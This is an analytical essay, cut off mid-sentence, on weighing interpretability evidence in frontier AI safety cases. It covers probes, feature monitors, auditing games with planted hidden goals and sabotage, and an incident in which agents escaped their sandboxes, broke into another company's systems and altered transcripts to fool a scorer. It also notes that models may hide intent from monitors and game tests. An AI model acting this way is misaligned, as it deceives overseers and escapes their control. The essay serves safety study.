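# How much weight regulators should give interpretability evidence in frontier AI safety cases

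## Safety cases, interpretability and the assessor's problem

In a safety case, a company sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use under particular conditions. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write them, and a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence. Since about 2024, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write them too. Some now base their arguments partly on evidence from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it works. An assessor, anyone who judges a safety case from outside the developer's team, must then decide how much weight to give that evidence.

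### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top-level claim, which must concern an outcome, such as the system posing no unacceptable risk, rather than whether the developer ran the best available tests. It can be numerical, and the paper's example sets the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks this claim into smaller claims and explains why the evidence supports them. Evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results. Scope defines the conditions under which the argument holds, such as the model version and safeguards. The developer has the burden of proof, since a reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

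Suppose a developer claims that a model has no hidden harmful goal and supports the claim with two pieces of evidence. The first is a behavioural test in which the developer gives the model several hundred simulated office tasks where it could lie to a supervisor or delete files it should keep, and the model does neither. The second is an interpretability finding. Researchers run a deception detector on recordings of the model's internal activity during those tasks, and the detector flags nothing.

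Neither fact supports the claim until the developer adds an argument explaining why a model with a harmful goal would have acted on it in these tasks, and why this detector would have picked the goal up. The scope might limit that argument to one version of the model, used with the developer's monitoring switched on, so that a retrained model would need a new case. Developers can easily skip the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise one published framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

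### From nuclear plants to AI models

Feakins and colleagues note that Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to question that approach, because a company could follow the rules without fully assessing its own system. Safety cases emerged as the alternative and later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

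Safety cases are widely used, but it is uncertain how well they work. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, although most practitioners consider them effective. Some critics argue that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that safety cases mostly create false assurance. Safety engineers call the worst outcome "paper safety", where the case merely justifies a decision that has already been made. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are at risk of this because they tend to write the case at the end of development. Aerospace engineers call an engine safe because of design decisions they made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. AI developers too often argue only that they looked for problems at release and found none.

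Still, the idea appealed to people working on AI for good reasons. Regulators would struggle to write detailed rules for a technology that changes this fast, and developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods and makes it responsible for defending them, but the defence is hard for regulators to check because they know less about the system.

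Companies have adopted the idea in different forms. Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as "an assessable argument" that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case for any model that reaches a critical capability level, the point at which it could pose a severe risk without safeguards. An internal governance body judges the remaining risk before external release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe. The policy says this argument would likely include evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it publishes risk reports on its models.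 According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), these reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

### Why developers look inside the model

The easiest AI safety case to make is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its plans for safety cases, it said that capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time could not cause them. That argument no longer works once a model is capable of serious harm. The developer then has to argue either that its safeguards would stop the model from causing harm or that the model would not try to.

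Behavioural evidence, drawn from what a model writes or does, is weakest for judging whether the model would try to cause harm. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better as a result. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected this problem to make safety cases rely more on evidence from inside models, but warned that even developers lacked the understanding this would require.

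Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This is behavioural evidence too, and it may be losing value. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gives this as one reason the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and towards tools that can help with safety now.

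### Four kinds of method

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces words. The weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine those transformations. Interpretability evidence comes from the activations or the weights. Most of the evidence discussed here comes from four kinds of method.

A probe is a simple classifier that scores a model's activations for one property, such as deception. To build one, researchers collect labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, record the model's activations on each, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Probes need little enough computation to run while a model is in use. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in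 which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task. But a probe can detect only what its examples contained, so if the hidden goal in the office-task case involves a sort of deception unlike anything in them, a low score is little evidence that the model is honest.

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. They break an activation into a small number of components, called features, from a large learned dictionary, and report how strongly each is active. A person or another model has to interpret the features, usually by reading the passages on which each is most active. An analyst might then search the office-task recordings for features with labels such as "concealment". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the dictionary can have unpredictable gaps, so a concept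 the model uses may have no feature at all.

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activation at a chosen strength and report how the model's behaviour changes. This lets them test whether an internal pattern drives the behaviour or merely accompanies it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on a rhyming couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was going to end with "rabbit". They steered the activation at the end of the first line towards "mouse", and the ending changed as they intended about half the time, occasionally with strange results. Simple steering can still work better than more elaborate tools. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet as an example.

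Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors all depend on choices that an assessor may never see. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each method needs either a dictionary or labelled examples, which somebody has to produce.

Activation-to-text methods, the newest of the four, describe an activation in ordinary language. In the version presented in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026), one copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a short text, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original, on the theory that if the activation can be recovered from the text, the text must have captured what was in it. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and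 1 is a perfect copy, the rebuilt activations score 0.6 to 0.8.

These texts are easy to read, which is useful but can make their errors convincing. Nothing in the training directly rewards a true description, and the method sometimes invents details. In the rabbit example, it mentioned someone wearing a white jacket, a detail that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anyone can catch that kind of error by checking the prompt, but an equally fluent error about the model's motives would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore reads the texts for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

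### Error rates and null results

A detector's miss rate is the share of cases with the fault in which it fails to report the fault. Its false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the fault in which it reports one. To measure either rate, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. No such cases occur naturally for hidden goals, so researchers create model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, to see whether auditors find it.

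Anthropic ran such a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor that used the activation-to-text method, but had no access to the training data used to plant the motivation, identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the method, the auditor succeeded in less than 3%. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still missed the motivation in at least 85% of attempts. The test covered one artificial fault in one model, so it doesn't establish the method's general miss rate.

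When a search finds no sign of a fault, the value of that null result to an assessor depends on how often the search misses the fault when it is present. If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden harmful goal, a detector with a miss rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5% will report nothing for 85 of the faulty models and 855 of the sound ones. About 9% of those 940 models have the hidden goal, compared with 10% of all the models, so the null result barely changes the assessor's estimate. With a miss rate of 10%, the figure would fall to about 1%.

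An alarm from the weaker detector would be more informative. It would flag 15 faulty models and 45 sound ones, so a flagged model would have a 25% chance of having a hidden goal, up from 10%. The tool can therefore give a developer good reason to investigate a model even if it gives a regulator very little reason to approve one.

### What the assessor cannot see

A finding about a model's internals looks more direct than a behavioural test. In the office tasks, the behavioural test shows only that the model did nothing wrong, while the detector seems to measure the goal itself. Anthropic similarly says its interpretability work is meant to find problems that are hard to see from the outside, such as stated reasoning that differs from what the model is doing.

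But few outsiders can check such a finding. Anyone with access to the model can repeat a behavioural test, and an assessor can read the transcripts, but repeating an interpretability finding requires the model's activations, the trained tool and people who know how to use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained tools for several openly available models. Outsiders can study the method, but they cannot repeat its readings of Claude Opus 4.6 unless Anthropic gives them access to the model's internals.

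Sometimes even the developer has nothing to check a finding against. The activation-to-text readings indicated that Claude recognised an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers acknowledge that no one can observe a model's beliefs to compare them with the readings. As indirect support, they report that the readings fell when they rewrote test inputs to look more realistic. This sensible check makes the general finding more credible than any single reading.

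Moreover, for a claim like "this model has no hidden harmful goal", the reassuring finding is nearly always a null result. The detector may have found nothing because there was no such goal, because it targeted the wrong pattern, or because the tasks never engaged the goal. Evaluation awareness could cause the last of these and also undermine the behavioural test. If the model recognised the office tasks as a test and its goal played no part in how it handled them, neither its behaviour nor its activations would reveal the goal.

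Safety engineers call this a common cause of failure, a single fact that makes several argument legs (separate lines of argument and evidence for the same claim) fail together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a standard form of argument in which a second safeguard catches what the first lets through. This argument works only if the safeguards are independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier work on why diverse evidence may not provide independent support. For example, results from two different instruments may not be independent if both are used on the same set of tasks.

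Outside review can still be very useful. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers found new problems in the public safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its models were unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims covertly. The problems were serious enough to affect what the case could be used for. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-generated paperwork can produce a coherent safety case that nobody involved sufficiently understands.

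Four conditions would each deal with part of the assessor's problem:

- The safety case should have independent argument legs, so that it still holds if the interpretability evidence turns out to be wrong.
- The interpretability evidence should come from methods that researchers have validated on known cases, with a measured miss rate and false-alarm rate.
- The assessor should apply a confidence discount, a deliberate reduction in the weight of the evidence, for whatever the method leaves unexplained or untested.
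- A third party should replicate the finding on the model that the safety case covers.

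## Proposals for the role of interpretability, from central to supporting

Researchers disagree about how much a safety case should depend on interpretability. Some have sketched cases in which the main reason to trust a model is that its developer examined its internals and found no harmful intent. Others would use interpretability as one check among several, or count a finding only when it suggests the model is unsafe. An assessor needs more reliable tools when a case depends mainly on interpretability, because that case fails if the tools miss something important, while one that uses them as an extra check may still hold.

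### A safety case built on features

In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected interpretability to help show that very capable models would not try to undermine the company's safety measures. It classed these models as AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), meaning that they could contribute to a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Grosse (2024) worked out what the argument might look like.

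Grosse published the sketches on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog as hypothetical examples, not as company policy. All three deal with sabotage by the model itself. One relies on interpretability, and another on AI control, which means showing that safeguards would stop the model even if it attempted sabotage. The third relies on the argument that training gave the model no incentive to attempt it. Grosse says that none of them fully deals with the risk.

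The interpretability argument has five main steps:

1. Researchers break the model's activations into features using dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.
2. They label the features. An automated labeller describes each one, and researchers also look for features that become active when they instruct the model to be misaligned or alter its activations to make it so.
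3. They pick out the dangerous ones. A feature of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in normal use. A feature of medium concern, such as deception, is a problem only in some contexts, since a model may lie quite properly while playing a party game.
4. The developer monitors these features while people use the model, both inside and outside the company. If the high-concern features become active "more than a handful of times", the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
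5. To test the whole procedure, a red team builds a model organism, for instance one that behaves well until it meets a secret trigger, and tries to get it past the researchers' checks.

Suppose the developer uses the model to maintain the software it runs on, and the model plans to insert a backdoor. Under this argument, the developer does not need to find the backdoor in the code, because the "harmful plan" feature becomes active while the model is planning it and the monitor records this. After a few such events, the developer withdraws the model. If the feature stays inactive for months, the developer presents this as evidence that the model has no such plans.

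The strict rule for withdrawing the model makes the argument attractive but also very demanding. If users have ten million conversations with the model each day, a high-concern feature that activates by mistake in one conversation in a million would do so about ten times a day. The developer would then have to withdraw a sound model almost at once. The developer could count only stronger activations as alarms, but might then miss a faint sign of a real plan.

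The argument also assumes that the model cannot hide its plans from the monitor. Grosse reasons that a model with no training signal about its own features would need implausibly advanced abilities to work out how to manipulate them. According to the sketch, a real safety case would have to justify this claim, and nobody yet has a clear idea how to do so. One early reader suggested that researchers could already test this by asking models of different sizes to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping their Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, and seeing whether larger models do better. A model that does well at this might also be able to suppress a feature for deception.

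Developers have to avoid training a model against the features they monitor, because this could teach the model to keep those features inactive while it continues planning.

### The trouble with finding the right features

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, raised a more basic objection to the first two steps. High-concern features are almost never active on ordinary data, because otherwise the developer would already have withdrawn the model. But dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur in the data researchers give it, and automated labelling needs examples of the feature being active. The method is therefore least able to find the features the safety case most depends on.

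Goldowsky-Dill discussed several ways around this. Researchers could learn the features from the model before safety training and hope that they carry over to the finished version. They could record the model's activations while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, but reading about a crime may not produce the same internal pattern as planning one. They could also tell the model to behave badly, but developers want a model to refuse catastrophic actions even when instructed to take them, so the better the safety training has worked, the less this approach should reveal. Altering the activations directly might produce the behaviour, but it is unclear how researchers would apply features learned from the altered model to the unaltered one.

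All these workarounds require a feature found in an artificial setting to also become active in a real one. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident of it. That is a serious problem for a safety case whose central claim needs high confidence.

Features of medium concern are easier to study because they also appear in harmless settings. Researchers can have a model play a dishonest car salesman, find the feature that activates when it lies, and then check whether the same feature activates when the model vouches for code that contains a backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill still wanted researchers to confirm that the feature carries over from the harmless setting to the harmful one.

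Checking interpretability evidence requires model organisms. Researchers can already make models that misbehave in response to a trigger planted in their training data, but a realistic scheming model is much harder to make. Goldowsky-Dill also considered waiting for the first model that really schemes against its developer and studying that one, which he called a risky game. This approach would be a reason to invest in AI control, since the developer would need to stay safe while dealing with the model.

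Anthropic's side accepted much of this in its reply, agreeing that finding high-concern features was an open problem and that there might be no single feature that indicates harmful intent well enough. Researchers might instead use circuits (groups of features that work together) or a rule that combines several features. Such a rule might raise an alarm when the "harmful plan" feature is active and the features for a fictional character's thoughts are not. This would reduce false alarms from fiction, but the monitor might miss a model that treated its own plan as part of a story.

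Until a developer solves this problem, an assessor cannot tell whether a monitor raises no alarms because the model has no harmful plans or because the developer never found the right feature. Two early readers of the sketches preferred the argument from AI control, and one of them cited the risk that interpretability would not advance far enough before developers needed it. Control has its own difficulties, but it doesn't require anyone to identify what the model intends.

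### Understanding a model and testing it

In 2025, Google DeepMind outlined another central role for interpretability, in a safety case based on understanding the model. The developer would have to know how the model makes decisions well enough to predict its behavior in untested situations, but would not need a complete list of dangerous features. An assessor could check the developer's claims by choosing new situations, asking for predictions, and seeing whether they came true.

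It is a good standard, but no developer is close to meeting it for a frontier model. In December of the same year, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the near-complete reverse-engineering of models as still far out of reach and gave several technical reasons. Dictionary learning leaves out a significant part of what the activations contain, and the company's interpretability team saw no sign that this error was going away. Models can also compensate when researchers disable one of their parts (self-repair), so removing a part may not show what it normally does. And recent models use tools and reason through long chains of steps, which makes the process that researchers have to explain much more complicated than producing a single word.

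Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a role that requires less understanding. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compared the aim to a medical scan that would be highly likely to find problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to correct what they found, and scan it again. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

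Amodei's best argument is that interpretability can provide a test independent of training. Training rewards a model for behaving well, but the model may learn only to appear well behaved. A scan that plays no part in training can help check for this because the model has not been trained to pass it. He warned developers against training models directly on interpretability results because that would destroy the scan's value as an independent test.

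A developer can lose that independence without meaning to. Suppose a scan finds a worrying feature, and the developer retrains the model and scans it again, repeating this until the scan no longer detects the feature after six rounds. The developer has in effect kept adjusting the model until it passed, and an assessor who saw only the final result would not know this. The history of the search, including how many scans the developer ran and what it changed after each one, would matter almost as much as the result.

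### One signal among several

Amodei's proposal draws on an intuition that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to find convincing. The intuition is that a deceptive model can write whatever its overseers want to read, but faking its internal processing seems much harder, so people should look inside a model to tell whether it is deceptive.

Nanda argued in 2025 that this reasoning holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition. Every tool for separating them makes errors. These problems would prevent very confident conclusions even about a model that was not trying to hide anything. Nanda suggested that a highly reliable safeguard might be one with a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He expected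 neither interpretability nor behavioural methods to reach that level for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough.

Critics of behavioural tests may also underrate how much developers can improve them. Nanda listed several possible improvements. Researchers could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model believes it has already concluded that it is not being tested. They could ask many copies of a model the same questions and look for inconsistencies, since the copies cannot coordinate their answers. They could also train a model to be more forthcoming, or set traps that seem to give it a chance to misbehave. Nanda considered monitoring written reasoning an easier gain than interpretability for the first very powerful systems.

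Nanda was less sure about the long term. Claiming that interpretability will never be highly reliable requires forecasting decades of research, and he acknowledged that large numbers of AI researchers working at high speed could change its prospects in ways he couldn't predict. His argument is therefore a stronger case for giving today's tools little weight than for limiting interpretability's weight permanently.

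Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, because its errors should differ from those of other methods. If behavioural tests and a probe miss different faulty models, a developer who uses both will catch more of them. The benefit shrinks if both methods miss the same models, which evaluation awareness could cause.

Nanda and his team put a similar view into practice with a change of direction they announced in December 2025. They stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and began to choose problems on which they could measure whether a method helped. An important reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders, on which they spent much of 2024. They had judged their progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activations. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew what a given improvement meant for any practical purpose.

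The team learned much more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor on unlearning, in which researchers try to remove particular knowledge from a model. Sparse autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better to build a dataset for that purpose. A developer's figures on how well its features reproduce the activations therefore give an assessor very little evidence of whether those features would reveal deception.

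Even tests on practical tasks can give misleading results. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking "I should lie now". If the benchmark contains mostly such lies, the detector will score very well but still miss strategic deception. An assessor would need to know what kinds of lies the benchmark contained before giving the score any weight.

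The team's favourite example of useful work used interpretability to repair a behavioural test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than directions taken from sparse autoencoders.

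Steering made a large contribution, because an assessor who saw only the original tests would have been badly misled. But it did not produce a separate argument that the model was safe, since the conclusion still came from observing the model's behaviour. Google DeepMind also notes that in this kind of work it is difficult to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced evaluation awareness rather than a side effect of the intervention. The 8% is strong evidence that the original 0% was wrong, but a much less certain estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

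### Counting only the bad news

Calling interpretability a supporting method leaves open how much a reassuring result should count. An assessor could adopt a stricter rule, counting bad findings against a model but giving null results little weight. Nanda comes close to this view, though he doesn't state it as a rule for regulators. He argues that near-certainty that a model is not deceptive may be out of reach, so the aim should be to maximise the chances of catching misalignment and to make deception riskier for the model.

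There is good reason to treat an alarm differently from a null result. An alarm gives investigators something specific to check. For example, the signs of evaluation awareness that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.6 gave them a hypothesis they could test by other means. A null result offers no such lead, and checking it requires separate experiments to find out whether the method would have detected the fault.

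Incentives are another reason an assessor can take a developer's bad news about its model at face value more readily than good news. The developer chooses the tool, the tasks and when to stop looking, and a weak search is the easiest way to get a clean result. Developers have much less reason to invent a problem with their own model.

One reply is that alarms are often wrong too. The feature for a harmful plan may activate because a user is writing a thriller, and a regulator that blocked every model with such a feature would block all models. This is a good objection to blocking a model automatically because of an alarm, but it does not weaken the case for investigating the alarm.

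Some null results deserve real weight. If a method has found nearly all the planted faults in a series of difficult tests, and a real fault would resemble the planted ones, then finding nothing is evidence that the fault is absent. How much that evidence should count depends on the method's miss rate, the share of planted faults it failed to find.

The rule might also lead developers to do less interpretability work, or to keep the results to themselves, if those results can only hurt their safety case. An assessor could reduce this problem by requiring developers to search for warning signs and treating a missing search as a gap in the safety case. Developers would then get credit for a thorough search, even though a clean result would add little to the case.

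Grosse's sketch and the stricter rule would treat alarms similarly, since a bad finding could end a model's use under either. They differ on the absence of alarms, which is the main evidence of safety in the sketch and almost worthless under the rule. While the methods' miss rate remains unknown, the rule is the safer default for an assessor, but it becomes harder to defend as developers test their methods better.

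### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic now uses interpretability more than it did when Grosse wrote the sketches, but it claims less for it than he imagined in them. In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that the company's tools for translating internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors it runs on deployed models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This places Anthropic among those who give interpretability a supporting role and suggests that Amodei's goal for 2027 will be hard to meet.

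The reasons for using the tools anyway are mostly that the alternatives are getting worse. Lindsey's concern about written reasoning extends beyond Claude, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also had to explain a growing number of incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning may not show this.

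These are strong arguments for developing the tools and using them in investigations, but they give assessors little reason to put more weight on a clean result. If written reasoning becomes less informative, the assessor has less evidence overall, but the reliability of the interpretability evidence doesn't change.

An incident at OpenAI illustrates the problem with relying on what models write. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reviews the published investigations. The independent evaluator METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched how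 to alter or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

Henry reports that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry concludes that the people who most needed to examine the model's internals never did.

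The incident is a good argument for keeping a model and its activations available to investigators, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. Henry also acknowledges that the tools for reading such long episodes are at an early stage, and cites Google DeepMind's judgement that most existing techniques do not handle them well.

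OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 in response to the year's events, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Most proposals apply safety cases later, to the decision to release a model. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

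Bu (2026) describes the requirements in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. The documentation must cover alignment training, containment in a secure environment, and real-time monitoring. Developers should check whether a model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour to them. The monitors should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

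As part of the review, a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders in research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the case's claims. In practice this resembles the warning-only rule, since one unresolved alert or one veto can stop training, but a lack of alerts from the monitor is not enough to approve it.

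None of the measures in Bu's account depends on reading a model's activations. A monitoring system could include probes, but nothing in the account suggests it must. A later overview, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), describes the company's safeguards as alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. For models used internally, it emphasises testing their alignment and closely monitoring their behaviour.

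OpenAI uses interpretability in its research. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) builds on earlier work at the company that compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers selected the features whose activity had changed most and searched those for the cause of the misbehaviour. They already knew that the model misbehaved and had an earlier version to compare it with. An assessor trying to rule out an unknown goal in a new model has neither advantage. A safety case with no interpretability evidence could apparently meet every requirement that Bu describes.

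## Controlled tests on models with planted faults

Researchers can measure how often an audit misses hidden goals only on models with planted faults, called model organisms. They usually do this through an auditing game. One team trains a fault into a model, a second team investigates the model without knowing what the fault is, and the experimenters compare the second team's findings with the planted fault.

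Some auditing games also include models without planted faults, since an auditor who called every model faulty would never miss a fault. The results apply to real audits only if planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones, which is doubtful.

### The first game and the training data

Marks and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in every recipe. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the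 model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover that the model's odd habits were all attempts to get high scores by exploiting reward models' errors.

Three of the four human teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark of auditing tools. The fault was fairly hard to find. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, this is the only major exercise in which the company worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover. But all four teams examined the same model, so we can learn little from the result about how many different faults a team would find.

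Later reruns with AI agents give a better idea of whether the auditors needed interpretability. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same model to an agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the motive in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents run in parallel, the rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were important to the agent's success. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may overstate its ability.

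The two kinds of tool were not entirely separate. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the sparse autoencoder may have worked as a complicated way of searching for those documents. In their rerun, agents that could search only the pretraining data, the general text a model learns from first, often looked up "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The activation-to-text method did not improve these agents' results. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they searched mainly the data from later stages of training, and the method did help them.

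An auditor who looked in the right place could therefore find the fault by searching the training data. An outside assessor may not have access to that data, and a natural fault may have no document that describes it. In the closest result to that situation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that agents with the activation-to-text method but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time.

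### Anthropic's later exercises

Anthropic says it has tested its own audits in four exercises, but it describes five. It reports that the audit found the fault in the first four but not in the latest.

| Exercise | Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human auditing game | A hidden motive to please reward models, in Claude Haiku 3.5 | Human auditors found it |
| Automated audit of odd behaviours | Ten behaviours, each written into the instructions of a Claude Sonnet 3.5 model | The agent found 7 of 10 |
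| Subtly misaligned variants | Misalignment produced by realistic training, in four Claude Sonnet 4 variants | The audit rated all four worse than their baselines |
| Overt saboteurs | Sabotage of Anthropic's work, in three Claude Sonnet 4.5 variants | The auditor found all three and flagged neither of two benign models |
| Memory-dependent sabotage | Bugs inserted into code after repeated use of one memory file | The audit missed it |

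The agent's success rate of seven in ten is almost no evidence about interpretability, because the agent looked for the behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations, and a person had to review the transcripts. The researchers had also put the behaviours into the models' instructions rather than their weights. In the most important of the three misses, the model was quietly doing poor work on research tasks, which an auditor could mistake for ordinary weakness. Anthropic says this was the only miss relevant to the risks its report covers.

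A brief manual review of the four subtly misaligned variants found deceptive behaviour serious enough to have triggered a major investigation in a real model. The review also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four baseline models, which Anthropic attributes to the way it trained them. The exercise shows that the audit could rank a worse model below a better one, which is easier than judging a single new model with no matched baseline.

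In the next exercise, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent tested these and two benign models, generating about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge all five models. He estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and below 50% for each benign model.

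The agent would have done much worse alone. Its summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, but the agent lost this evidence by averaging over thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. He relied on behavioural evidence throughout, so the success does not directly support interpretability.

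In the exercise the audit failed, the model inserted bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic had chosen a behaviour that would be difficult to detect, but had not taught the model to conceal it or avoid mentioning it. The company's monitoring of models in use did catch the sabotage, and its monitoring of training flagged the data that produced it. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's safeguards as a whole, but not of the audit.

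The miss is also an example of how different methods can fail for the same reason, since an interpretability tool applied to the same sessions might have found nothing either. Anthropic reports one verdict for the whole audit and no separate score for its interpretability tools.

### What so few tests can establish

If we take Anthropic's own count of four exercises with one failure, the audits succeeded 75% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, however, runs from about 19% to 99%. To find the lower limit, the standard exact method asks how low the true rate *p* could be before three or more successes in four tests would have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

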